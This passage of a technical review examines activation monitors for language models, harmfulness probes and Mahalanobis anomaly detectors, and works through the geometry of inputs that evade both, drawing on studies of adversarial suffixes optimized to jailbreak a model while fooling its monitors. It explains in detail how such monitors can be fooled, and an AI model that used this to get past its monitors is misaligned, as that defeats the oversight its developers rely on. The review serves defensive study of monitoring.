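# Inputs that evade both a harmfulness probe and an activation anomaly detector

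## Harmfulness probes, anomaly detectors and the case for pairing them

Activation monitoring supervises a large language model by scoring its internal activations, either alongside or instead of its input and output text. Developers want such monitors mainly to catch jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to make a safety-trained model produce material it would otherwise refuse to produce. Two kinds of monitor recur in the research. A harmfulness probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples of harmful and benign text. An anomaly detector is fitted to benign text alone and flags whatever differs too much from it. Researchers have proposed running the two together because they expect an input disguised well enough to pass the probe to be unusual enough for the detector to flag. The pair does help against failures that nobody deliberately optimized for, but attackers have since found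 single inputs that pass both.

### Hidden states and the probes that read them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, then passes the list through a stack of layers that each update it based on that token and everything before it. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that is widely used in this literature, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The model computes every word of its reply from these states, which is why people hope to detect problems in them.

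A probe turns a hidden state $h$ into a harmfulness score. The simplest version, the mean-difference probe, subtracts the average hidden state of the benign training examples from that of the harmful ones to get a vector $w$. The score $w^\top h$ measures how far the state lies in the direction from typical benign to typical harmful. A logistic-regression probe also uses a weighted sum. It computes $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Training chooses the weights that best fit the labels, so this probe can discount directions in which both classes vary a lot. A small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) adds nonlinear steps, so its boundary between harmful and benign can bend.

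The choice of token also matters. A prompt-based monitor reads the last token of the prompt, after the model has processed the whole request but before it starts to answer. A generation-based monitor reads the tokens of the reply. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) built both for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*. In most cases they scored several layers separately and averaged the scores. They trained their probes on ordinary benign chats, some harmless questions that sound dangerous, and harmful requests with harmful replies, but no jailbreaks. Even so, the logistic-regression and MLP probes caught over 90% of successful jailbreaks for the median type of attack, at a threshold that flagged 1% of benign cases. Mean-difference probes did worse, and reading the reply worked better than reading the prompt.

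That is a strong starting point for a method that takes so little compute. But attackers designed those jailbreaks to get past the model's refusals, not to evade a probe.

### Fitting a detector to benign text

To build an anomaly detector, the defender runs many benign prompts or conversations through the model, collects the hidden states at a chosen layer and token, and fits a probability distribution to them. A new state counts as anomalous if it is improbable under that distribution.

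The usual distribution is a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. It has a mean $\mu$, the average benign state, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the states vary in each direction. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$D^2(h) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)$$

The inverse covariance makes $D$ a distance in standard deviations. Suppose benign states have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. A step of length 1 from the mean adds 0.01 to $D^2$ along the first direction and 100 along the second. The detector can therefore flag a small movement in a direction where benign states hardly vary, yet miss a much larger one where they vary widely. Ranking states by $D^2$ is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under the Gaussian. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021), a study of linguistic anomalies in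 an older language model, derives the negative log-likelihood of a state as a constant plus $D^2$, although following the equation through gives half of $D^2$.

If benign states followed a Gaussian, $D^2$ would average $d$, the number of entries in the state. An ordinary state with 4,096 entries would then have a distance of about 64, so the defender can tell whether a distance is unusually large only by comparing it with the distances of benign text.

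The covariance is the awkward part. For a state of 4,096 numbers, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If the defender estimates it from 2,000 benign prompts with one state each, at least 2,097 directions show no variation at all, and the formula would have to divide by zero. With somewhat more data than dimensions the inverse exists, but the estimate makes the narrowest directions look narrower than they are, and harmless states get huge scores for trivial deviations. The standard remedy is shrinkage, which blends the measured covariance $S$ with a plain sphere of the same average variance:

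$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)}{d}\,I$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}(S)$ is the total variance, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to blend. Blending gives every direction some variance, so the blended matrix can be inverted reliably.

Shrinkage does not make up for a very small sample. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, fitted a shrunken Gaussian to a summary of 15 numbers per prompt. With 100 calibration prompts per class, their threshold was 4.71 and they caught all 164 test attacks. With ten per class, the threshold rose to 11.03 and detection fell to 79.3%. Another approach is to use fewer dimensions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), which studies models deliberately trained to misbehave in certain contexts, fits a mean and covariance at each layer and also tries measuring distance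 only along the directions in which trusted data varies most. This is stable but ignores every other direction.

A variational autoencoder does not assume that benign states follow a bell curve. It is a neural network trained to compress each benign state into a short code and rebuild the state from that code. Its anomaly score combines the reconstruction error with how unusual the code is. Bailey and colleagues fitted one alongside their Gaussian detector.

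### Thresholds and the false-alarm budget

Both kinds of detector output a score and flag a case when its score exceeds a threshold $t$. Researchers conventionally choose $t$ so that a fixed share $\alpha$ of benign cases, usually 1%, score above it. When $\alpha$ is 1%, the share of harmful cases that score above $t$ is the recall at 1% false positives.

The older practice is to report AUROC, an average over all possible thresholds, which equals the chance that a random harmful case outscores a random benign one. A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose 5% of benign requests score higher than every harmful request and the other 95% score lower. The AUROC is 0.95, yet any threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of benign traffic catches no harmful requests. The thresholds that make the AUROC look good are ones no operator would choose, because a chatbot that refused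 one benign request in twenty would annoy its users. Recall at a fixed false positive rate has a different weakness, which is that it can change sharply when the rate changes slightly. Bailey and colleagues warn that in a few of their cases recall is much higher at 2% false positives than at 1%.

An operator with two detectors also needs a rule for combining their outputs. The either-flag rule raises an alarm when at least one detector fires. The both-flag rule raises an alarm only when both fire, as in JBShield, the jailbreak defence that Derya and Sunar re-examined. An attacker must evade both detectors under the either-flag rule, but needs to evade only one under the both-flag rule.

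The either-flag rule raises the false alarm rate. Two detectors that each flag 1% of benign traffic can together flag up to 2%, or 1.99% if their mistakes are independent. To guarantee a total of at most 1%, the operator has to set each detector to flag about 0.5%, or divide the 1% unevenly between them. If measurements on benign traffic show that the detectors often flag the same requests, the operator can loosen both thresholds a little.

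There is reason to expect little overlap between the two methods' false positives. Probes tend to flag harmless requests that sound harmful. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls these pseudo-malicious prompts, and one of its examples is a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. An anomaly detector flags harmless requests of a kind its builder never collected, which can be on any topic.

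### Performance when nobody is attacking

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest test of pairing. Its benchmark, MOOD, tests how monitors handle failures that their developers did not foresee. Off-the-shelf safety classifiers have trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find failures that are new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own classifier on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 labelled conversations, and tested it on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of the training data.

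Feng and colleagues used a guard model as their classifier. This is a whole language model fine-tuned to label conversations safe or unsafe, so it is much larger than a probe. Their main anomaly detector is the Gaussian one, fitted to the guard model's own final-layer states on safe conversations. They combined the two scores in a weighted sum, $S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda S_{\text{anomaly}}$, instead of using the either-flag rule. The weight $\lambda$ is needed because Mahalanobis distances typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard model's scores are far smaller. They chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so the test failures were not used for tuning. The table below gives recall at 1% false positives with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, as the base. The top row covers the familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, which Feng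 and colleagues include in their averages along with the seven failures kept out of training.

| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | Guard model plus Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds, present in training | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
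| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 44.8% |

Every row improves, and jailbreaks improve most. The average over the seven unfamiliar failures alone rises from 31.3% to 38.1%. The eight-row average rises for all six base models tested, by between 2.6 and 7.6 points. Adding perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is to a language model trained on safe conversations, let a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters reach 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter guard model without anomaly detection. The pair still misses more than nine in ten cases of tool deception and insecure code, evidently because a failure can be unfamiliar to the people who built the training set without being far from the benign mean.

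The 46.3% for jailbreaks is also surprisingly low compared with the 90% that Bailey and colleagues got from much smaller classifiers. The figures are not directly comparable because the two teams used different models, attacks and training data. One likely reason for the gap is that Bailey and colleagues built their jailbreaks from the same collection of harmful requests that supplied their training examples, so the probe had already been trained on the subject matter, though not the wording.

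The Gaussian's performance depends heavily on which hidden states it is fitted to. The 44.8% average comes from the last token of the fine-tuned guard model. When Feng and colleagues pooled over tokens instead, or took states from the original model before fine-tuning, the average fell to between 39.3% and 40.6%, barely above the guard model alone. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, report similar sensitivity in vision models, where Mahalanobis detection worked well or badly depending on the model's pretraining data and fine-tuning. A Gaussian fitted to a layer chosen for convenience may therefore not perform as well as this one did.

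The benefit shrinks, too, as the false-alarm budget tightens. In a separate comparison across thresholds, where the pair's figure at 1% is 43.1% rather than 44.8%, adding the Mahalanobis distance was worth 12.2 points of recall at 2% false positives, 4.3 points at 1% and only 1.2 points at 0.5%. The guard model alone lost 5.1 points when its threshold moved from 1% to 0.5%. That last number is what an operator pays up front for an either-flag rule with an evenly split budget: the anomaly detector has to bring in about five points of fresh catches before the pair breaks even. (These figures are somewhat noisy. The benchmark has 2,160 familiar safe conversations for setting thresholds, so the 0.5% threshold rests on about eleven of them.)

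The 1% false-alarm budget only covers benign traffic that resembles the training data. Feng and colleagues machine-translated safe conversations into Swahili, and the pair flagged 98.4% of them, while the guard model alone flagged none. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian, the rate dropped to 7.6% and recall on the failures did not change. They take this as a sign that developers can easily remove such false alarms. They have a point, since 20 examples is very few. But 7.6% is still far over budget, developers have to notice each new kind of benign traffic before they can fix its false alarms, and every fix enlarges the region that the detector accepts as normal.

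Other recent results agree, though with less detail. The same four authors had earlier presented a benchmark called MAAD, and according to Derya and Sunar, its strongest baseline overall across seven failure modes was Mahalanobis distance on hidden states. Derya and Sunar also describe Representational Contrastive Scoring, a 2025 detector for models that take images as well as text. It compares a state's distance from benign data with its distance from malicious data at a single layer, and its developers report that it beats a detector that models only benign inputs. Because it needs malicious examples, it is not strictly an anomaly detector, but combines anomaly detection and harmfulness probing in one score.

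The detector it beat is JailDAM (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). JailDAM compares each input with a bank of unsafe concepts, which GPT-4o wrote from content policies. An autoencoder is trained on the similarity patterns that benign inputs produce, and inputs it reconstructs badly count as likely attacks. Across three collections of image-and-text jailbreaks, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.955, against 0.851 for the best rival. This is encouraging for detection from benign examples, but it provides little evidence about hidden states, because JailDAM uses embeddings from CLIP, a separate image-and-text encoder, rather than the internals of the protected model. The benign inputs also came from a different dataset than the attacks, so the detector may be partly detecting the difference between datasets. The paper does not report recall at 1% false positives.

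### What an attacker may know

None of those tests used an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the detector it must evade. How much an adaptive attacker can do depends on their level of access.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would raise or lower any score. Zhang and colleagues also give their white-box attacker the deployed detector. A gray-box attacker sees scores but not gradients. In the version Bailey and colleagues tested, the attacker gets the probe's score and the model's output scores for each possible next token, and has to search by trial and error. The weakest attacker learns only whether the system blocked each request. Most users of a commercial service are in roughly this position, and they may not even learn whether a refusal came from the monitor or the model.

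Most of the attacks append an optimized adversarial suffix to a harmful request. A token suffix consists of real tokens, so anyone could type it. An embedding suffix consists of vectors that the attacker feeds to the model in place of token embeddings, the lists of numbers that normally represent words. These vectors can take values that no word has, which makes an effective suffix far easier to find. Bailey and colleagues could optimize one embedding suffix to work across many requests, but they had to optimize a new token suffix for each request. However, only someone who runs the model can feed it vectors, and that person could also run it without a monitor. Embedding attacks are therefore best treated as a worst case. A detector that withstands them will probably withstand token suffixes too, but failure against them doesn't establish whether the detector would fail against attacks that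 are practical to carry out.

Studies define the attack success rate differently. Some count every attempt that obtains harmful output, while others count only those that also evade the detector. Zhang and colleagues report the first rate multiplied by the share of attacks that the detector misses. This product equals the share of attempts that both succeed and evade the detector only if the detector catches successful and failed jailbreaks equally often. That is doubtful, because a suffix that fails to jailbreak the model may also produce different hidden states from one that succeeds.

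### Why pairing should work

Feng and colleagues describe one component as checking whether a conversation is safe and the other as checking whether it resembles anything the monitor has encountered before. A "no" on either check is grounds for an alarm. They had unforeseen failures in mind, but the idea extends naturally to a determined opponent, and the argument for that case is stronger than it may first appear.

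The argument for pairing a harmfulness probe with an anomaly detector is that the freedom that lets an attacker evade the probe alone also makes the attack detectable. The probe is trained on a limited set of labelled text, so its scores far from that text are extrapolations. A linear probe also measures only one direction out of 4,096. An attacker can push the state along that direction until the score looks benign, and the attack's objective does not constrain the other 4,095. There are many directions in which benign states hardly vary, and a push chosen without regard to them will almost certainly move the state along some of them, which sharply increases the Mahalanobis distance.

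Suppose the attacker stays among the benign states. The probe has most of its benign examples there, its scores deserve the most trust there, and the model normally gives harmless answers. The model computes its reply from its hidden states, so a reply that explains how to smuggle a bomb onto an aircraft needs states that carry that content. Those states should differ from the states behind a recipe or a tax question in some way that a probe can learn. An input that moves away from the harmful examples is therefore exposed to the anomaly detector, unless it moves in among the benign ones, where it should no longer produce the harmful reply.

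Neither detector requires the defender to foresee the attack. The probe can be trained with labelled examples of known harms, and the anomaly detector needs only benign text, which is plentiful. The attacker has to find a single input that produces a harmful reply, a low probe score and a low anomaly score.

The weak point in the argument is the assumption that a state near the benign ones is either harmless or visible to the probe. Bailey and colleagues describe two possibilities. If harmful replies could arise only from states aligned with a single harmfulness direction, an attacker could not fool a linear probe that had found this direction without losing the harmful reply. If many regions of the activation space can lead to harmful replies, some may overlap with the states produced by ordinary benign text, and an attacker who finds one does not have to trade off evading one detector against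 evading the other.

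## The geometry: when one hidden state can satisfy both detectors

Whether an attacker can find such a region depends on how three sets of hidden states overlap. Let $H$ be the states from which the model goes on to write harmful output, $P$ the states that the probe passes, and $A$ the states that the anomaly detector passes. The attacker also needs an input that puts the model into the chosen state, so let $R$ be the states that some available input produces. Under the either-flag rule, pairing closes the gap only if

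$$R \cap H \cap P \cap A = \varnothing,$$

meaning that no reachable state lies in all three sets at once.

Successful attacks on each detector separately do not show that one state can evade both. An attack on the probe alone finds a state in $H$ and $P$, and an attack on the anomaly detector alone finds one in $H$ and $A$. Those two states may be far apart, and the intersection of all three sets may be empty.

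The defender also can't simply shrink the overlap of $P$ and $A$. With each detector set at 1% false positives, at least 98% of benign states lie in both, and rejecting those states would block ordinary users. Whether a harmful input can evade both detectors depends on whether $H$ extends into this overlap.

An experiment by Bailey and colleagues gives good evidence that $H$ is large. An attacker and a defender took turns for more than 70 rounds. In each round, the attacker optimized an embedding suffix to jailbreak the model and evade the current prompt-based probe, and the defender then retrained the probe on all the suffixes so far. The retrained probe caught every past suffix, but the attacker could still find new ones. The jailbreaks also kept working, although their success rate against an ensemble of linear probes became erratic and averaged around 50%. If harmful replies required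 one particular direction, the attacker should have stopped finding successful suffixes early on.

They also plotted the attacked states along two principal components, the axes that capture the most variation in the data, and the states moved around inside the benign cluster from round to round. This is only suggestive, because a state can sit in the middle of the cluster in two dimensions and lie far outside it in the other 4,094. The attacks targeted only the probe, so they show that $H$ and $P$ overlap in many places, but not whether any of those places lies in $A$.

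### A worked example in 4,096 dimensions

An idealized case makes it possible to calculate how much each detector constrains the attacker. Suppose that benign states follow an exact Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions and that the defender knows its mean and covariance perfectly. Choose coordinates so that $z_1, \dots, z_{4096}$ are a state's deviations from the benign mean along independent directions, each measured in benign standard deviations. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then a plain sum:

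$$D^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_{4096}^2$$

We assume the probe uses only $z_1$ and flags high values. Any linear probe can be written this way by rotating the coordinates so that its direction comes first. The probe's threshold is 2.33 standard deviations, which benign states exceed 1% of the time.

If benign hidden states are Gaussian, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, and the defender can use that distribution to set the anomaly detector's threshold. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this standard result to monitor the internal states of trained agents. In 4,096 dimensions, the distribution has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 4096} \approx 90.5$, so one benign state in a hundred scores above about 4,310.

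Now take ordinary benign states and shift them all by a fixed amount.

| Shift, in benign standard deviations | Average $D^2$ | Flagged by probe | Flagged by anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 along the probe direction | 4,121 | 99.6% | 2% |
| 14.6 along the probe direction | 4,309 | nearly 100% | 50% |
| 22 along the probe direction | 4,580 | nearly 100% | 99.6% |
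| 0.23 in each of the other 4,095 directions | 4,313 | 1% | about 50% |
| 1 in each of the other 4,095 directions | 8,191 | 1% | nearly 100% |

A shift of 5 along the probe's direction is very large for the probe, which measures only that direction. The same shift adds only 25 to the anomaly score, which varies by about 90 from one benign prompt to the next. The anomaly detector detects half the cases only when the shift is nearly three times as large.

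The bottom two rows show the reverse. Moving the hidden state by less than a quarter of a standard deviation along each of the other 4,095 directions leaves the probe's reading unchanged, but the small shifts add up and trigger the anomaly detector half the time. The argument for pairing the detectors is right that they complement each other.

But in the same example, it is easy to evade both detectors by lowering $z_1$ from 5 to 2.3 in a state with ordinary values everywhere else. The probe does not flag the resulting state, and its anomaly score is about 4,100, which is normal. Nothing in the geometry of the two detectors prevents this. The only possible obstacle is that the model might stop producing the harmful reply, which neither detector controls.

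### Why evasion carries over more easily in one direction

Bailey and colleagues found that suffixes optimized against a Gaussian anomaly detector also fooled prompt-based probes, but suffixes optimized against probes did not fool the anomaly detectors. One would expect the second result from the table, because even a very small deviation in the directions that the probe ignores triggers the anomaly detector.

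The first result is harder to explain. Bailey and colleagues sketch a two-dimensional case in which the anomaly detector draws a boundary around the benign cluster. To evade that detector, an attack has to end up inside the boundary, where the probe also classifies it as harmless. They call these geometric intuitions "speculation", and their caution is warranted because the geometry changes with the number of dimensions.

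In two dimensions, a Gaussian detector set at 1% false positives flags any state more than 3.03 standard deviations from the benign mean. An unflagged state can therefore be only slightly past the probe's own threshold of 2.33 along the probe direction. Shifting a benign state by 5 standard deviations in that direction would trigger the anomaly detector about 98% of the time in two dimensions, but 2% of the time in 4,096. The detector's threshold in 4,096 dimensions is 65.6 standard deviations, so a state that matched the benign mean in every other direction could be 65 standard deviations out along the probe direction without being flagged.

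A state's deviation along any single direction, measured in benign standard deviations, cannot exceed $D$, so an anomaly score below $2.33^2$, or about 5.4, would guarantee that the state passes the probe. But the defender cannot set the anomaly threshold that low, because benign states have an average score of 4,096. Getting under the actual threshold therefore guarantees almost nothing about whether the state passes the probe.

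An attack that pushes the anomaly score as low as possible can also evade the probe. The gradient of $D^2$ in direction $i$ is $2z_i$, so it is five times as large in a direction 5 standard deviations out as in a direction 1 out, and each step of gradient descent shrinks every deviation by the same factor. A state with $z_1 = 5$ and otherwise ordinary deviations passes the probe once its deviations have shrunk to 0.47 of their original size. By then $D^2$ has dropped from 4,120 to about 890. The attack that Bailey and colleagues ran has no built-in stopping point at the threshold, because the detector's score is part of the quantity it minimizes. An attack that stopped as soon as the score fell below the threshold would probably transfer less, since it might leave $z_1$ almost unchanged.

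This explanation has two weaknesses. First, a real attack can change the hidden state only through the input, and the model's layers determine which directions respond. Second, the explanation assumes steps that are equal in standard deviations. If they were equal in the model's own units instead, the directions in which benign states hardly vary would collapse first, and the probe score would fall early only if the probe happened to read one of those directions.

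The incentive to reduce $z_1$ is also small. Bringing $z_1$ from 5 down to 2.33 removes about 20 points from a score of 4,120, or half a percent. If the harmful reply depended on a large $z_1$, an optimizer balancing the two aims could leave $z_1$ alone and lower the score in other ways. The evasion transferred anyway, which suggests the model did not need a large displacement along the probe's direction to comply. The measured transfer is therefore partly evidence about $H$, and the shape of the detectors cannot fully explain it.

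A score of 890 would itself be abnormal, about 35 standard deviations below the benign average. A Gaussian is densest at its mean, but in high dimensions almost no samples fall near it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes testing whether an input belongs to the typical set, the thin shell around the mean where nearly all samples fall. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) describes the same mismatch between where density is highest and where samples fall. An ordinary Mahalanobis alarm flags only high scores, so it passes a state that is implausibly close to the mean.

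A defender could easily add a lower threshold. It would catch an attacker who minimized the score without knowing about the threshold, but an attacker who knew could aim for a score of 4,096 instead. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that nobody had yet made typicality work for judging individual samples, except with simple distributions.

### Resemblance, rarity and harm

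The overlap can contain harmful states because both detectors measure proxies for harm. The probe measures how closely a state resembles the examples its developers labelled harmful, and the anomaly detector measures how rare the state is. Both properties often coincide with harm, which is why the detectors work as well as they do on inputs that nobody has optimized against them.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined what probes detect. The researchers trained classifiers on last-token, last-layer states from several open models. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out text from the training collections. But on harmful requests from two other collections, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classifiers trained on one of two harmful sets recognized only 7.5% to 41.7%. The researchers then had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their sentence structure, for instance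 by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. A Llama classifier that had been 99.5% accurate on the original requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, labelled only 20.6% of the rewrites benign. After GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites to remove the telltale phrasing, the classifier labelled 96.0% of them benign.

So these probes had learned the phrasing of a harmful request at least as much as its meaning. A simple word-counting classifier did nearly as well on the original task. How far this applies to better-trained probes is unclear, because Wang and colleagues used narrow training sets, while Bailey and colleagues trained their probes on data that included harmless questions with alarming vocabulary. Still, the training examples determine the region $P$ for any probe, and harmful states that those examples don't cover can fall inside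 it.

An anomaly detector can flag inputs that are unusual for reasons other than the one it is meant to detect. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports an attempt to catch backdoor triggers, which are inputs that switch on behaviour someone planted in a model during training. The detector compared the hidden states of a fine-tuned model with those of the original and flagged unusually large differences, using 5,000 ordinary prompts to set the threshold. Harmful requests without any trigger also produced large differences, sometimes larger than those with the trigger, and the paper judges the method impractical. In robotics, *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) warns that a Mahalanobis detector can reject successful inspections that looked different from earlier successes.

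A harmful request can be fluent, and an attacker can optimize an input to look typical. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless argues that adversarial prompts are "by definition" out of distribution, because they have to deviate from natural language to exploit a model. There is some evidence for this view, since Mahalanobis distance separated 10,000 safe text embeddings from 2,000 toxic ones with an AUROC of 0.944. But the people who wrote the toxic text weren't trying to evade a detector, so the result can't establish that all adversarial prompts are out of distribution, especially those optimized for typicality.

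*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) finds the direction in which the hidden states of 200 safe prompts vary most, then measures the angle between that direction and a new prompt's hidden state. Harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones in Qwen3.5-0.8B but smaller angles in Qwen2.5-0.5B, so the method has to flag both unusually large and unusually small angles. The AUROC was at least 0.937 for every model variant. However, the precision figures imply that catching 90% of harmful prompts would mean flagging between 7% and 13% of safe ones, far above a 1% false-positive limit.

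The harmful prompts in that study also clustered tightly, with roughly a tenth of the angular spread of the safe prompts. This may be due more to the distinctive imperative style of AdvBench requests than to their harmfulness. If so, the anomaly detector was also responding to phrasing, and rewording the requests would weaken both detectors at once.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) studies classifiers and proposes that the useful signal for detecting anomalies comes mostly from directions that hardly matter for classification. This fits the idea that the harmfulness probe and the anomaly detector monitor different things. It also suggests a problem for the defender, because if a direction has little influence on the model's output, an attacker can return the activation along it to a benign value without weakening the attack much.

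### Reading one token leaves the others unconstrained

The example so far simplifies by treating a single hidden state as if it determined the whole reply. A prompt-based monitor reads only the state at the last prompt token, but at each layer, every new token in the reply draws on the stored states of all earlier tokens, including the harmful request, the suffix and the reply so far. Information about the request can therefore pass directly from the request's tokens to the reply without going through the state that the monitor scores.

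The last prompt token matters because the model predicts the first word of its reply there, and refusals usually begin at that word. But an attacker only needs a harmless-looking opening such as "Here". Many benign prompts lead to the same word, so a state that produces it need not be rare or resemble a harmful example. Refusals are uncommon once a reply is under way. Bailey and colleagues note that one of the ordinary jailbreaks in their test set exploits this by supplying the first 20 tokens of a compliant answer and letting the model continue.

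A generation-based monitor is harder to evade because it reads the tokens at which the model writes the harmful material. Evading it also constrains the prompt's hidden states to some extent, since the reply's states depend on them. A suffix that makes the whole reply look benign has therefore probably changed how the model represents the request. This would help explain why, in their experiments, attacks on probes that read the reply also fooled probes that read the prompt, but attacks on prompt-reading probes did not fool reply-reading ones.

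Even so, the monitors in that study average their scores over tokens, so many low-scoring tokens can offset a few high-scoring ones. An embedding suffix also gives an attacker fine control over the scores. Bailey and colleagues optimized one so that the monitor's scores, laid out by token and layer, formed a working QR code while the model gave instructions for smuggling a bomb through airport security.

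### Where real hidden states depart from the example

The Gaussian assumption is convenient, and *How is BERT surprised?* defends it as the distribution that assumes the least beyond a given mean and covariance. Real data fit it to varying degrees. Ganguly and colleagues found that the distances of 10,000 safe text embeddings from their mean closely followed the theoretical curve for a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian. However, those embeddings came from a separate encoder, not from the hidden states of a chat model.

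*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found much heavier tails in several image models. In one of them, SwinV2-B, the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more than they would under a Gaussian. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the Mahalanobis detector also accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 31.3% for a model whose features were closer to Gaussian. Short vectors got low anomaly scores whether or not the image was familiar, and shortening the vectors of unfamiliar images made those images harder to detect.

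Even mild departures from a Gaussian matter in 4,096 dimensions. Suppose the overall size of a benign state's deviation varies by 10% from prompt to prompt. To keep false positives at 1%, the defender would have to raise the alarm threshold from about 4,310 to roughly 6,200. A shift along the probe direction would then have to reach about 46 standard deviations, instead of 14.6, before the anomaly detector caught half the cases, while the probe's threshold would barely move. Müller and Hein address this by rescaling every vector to the same length before fitting the Gaussian. Janiak and colleagues make the amount of rescaling adjustable and choose it using only the geometry of the normal data.

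Uneven variance causes a different problem. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the most variable entry of the hidden state accounted for about 9% of total variance on average, and the top five for about 19%. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports much greater concentration in models with very large entries, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, where values reach 8,000. In the middle layers of these models, one or two components explain 50% to 90% of the variance, compared with hundreds in models such as Llama-3-8B, whose largest values reach only 30 to 40.

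A perfectly known covariance would correct for this, but shrinkage does not. Suppose a direction has a hundredth of the average variance, and the defender blends in 10% of the average variance. The blended variance is then about eleven times the true one, so a shift of 5 benign standard deviations adds 2.3 to the anomaly score instead of 25. Shrinkage therefore reduces the score most along the narrow directions that the case for pairing relied on.

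The example also uses one layer, whereas Bailey and colleagues averaged scores over layers. If 32 layers varied independently, averaging would cancel much of the benign noise, and the detector would catch a shift of 5 standard deviations in every layer about 22% of the time, up from 2% with one layer. A shift confined to one layer would be harder to catch, since it would have to reach about 35 standard deviations for the detector to flag half the cases. Real layers are far from independent because each one adds an update to the state it receives, so averaging will cancel less of the noise.

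The remaining omission is the set $R$, where the difference between embedding suffixes and token suffixes matters. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that transformer blocks of the usual modern design can produce any output vector if their inputs can take any value. Each block normalizes its input, computes an update from the normalized version and adds that update to the original input. Normalization keeps the update bounded, and a continuous map that moves every point by no more than a bounded distance still covers the whole space. Architecture alone therefore rules out very little for an attacker who can supply arbitrary vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that the theorem does not provide a way to find the input that produces a given output.

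An attacker who can only type prompts can reach fewer hidden states than one who edits them directly. A model's vocabulary is finite, so prompts can produce only a countable set of states. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that adding a fixed vector to a model's hidden state almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces exactly. They conclude that manipulating a model through its activations is not evidence that a user could do the same with a prompt. But $P$ and $A$ are regions with volume, and any prompt whose state falls inside both will pass, so an attacker does not need an exact match. The theorem therefore leaves open whether some token suffix reaches the overlap with $H$.

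Bailey and colleagues looked for an embedding suffix that would preserve a model's output while making its hidden states nearly perpendicular to the original ones. By the time the states were as dissimilar as those of two unrelated prompts, the output was mostly incoherent. This result does little to help the defender, because an attacker facing an anomaly detector wants ordinary states. Their code experiments are more encouraging, because when they evaded monitors on more layers, a model still wrote SQL queries but got more of them wrong. The size of $H$ therefore depends on the attacker's goal, because fewer states will produce a correct answer to a hard problem than will produce a merely compliant one.

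## Tests in which an input optimized against one detector is scored by the other

A researcher can test whether a real model has harmful states that neither detector flags by optimizing an input against one detector and scoring it with the other. Bailey and colleagues ran this test on a set of detectors. They posted the work in December 2024 and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. The one-way transfer discussed in the previous section comes from these tests.

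### The detectors and the attack

The harmfulness experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and models derived from it. The benign text came from UltraChat, a large collection of ordinary dialogues, and XSTest, a set of harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake. Bailey and colleagues had Llama write the replies to these benign requests and removed the few it refused. The harmful requests and replies came from a dataset released with Circuit Breakers, a method of training models to resist jailbreaks.

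They trained a mean-difference probe, a logistic-regression probe, a small MLP, and a quadratic probe, whose boundary can curve. The Gaussian anomaly detector used a separate mean and covariance for each layer, with shrinkage. Its benign text included the XSTest questions, some of which contain alarming words. Including them should reduce false alarms on harmless questions, but it also makes a harmful request less likely to stand out for its wording alone.

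The attacker looks for a suffix $s$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

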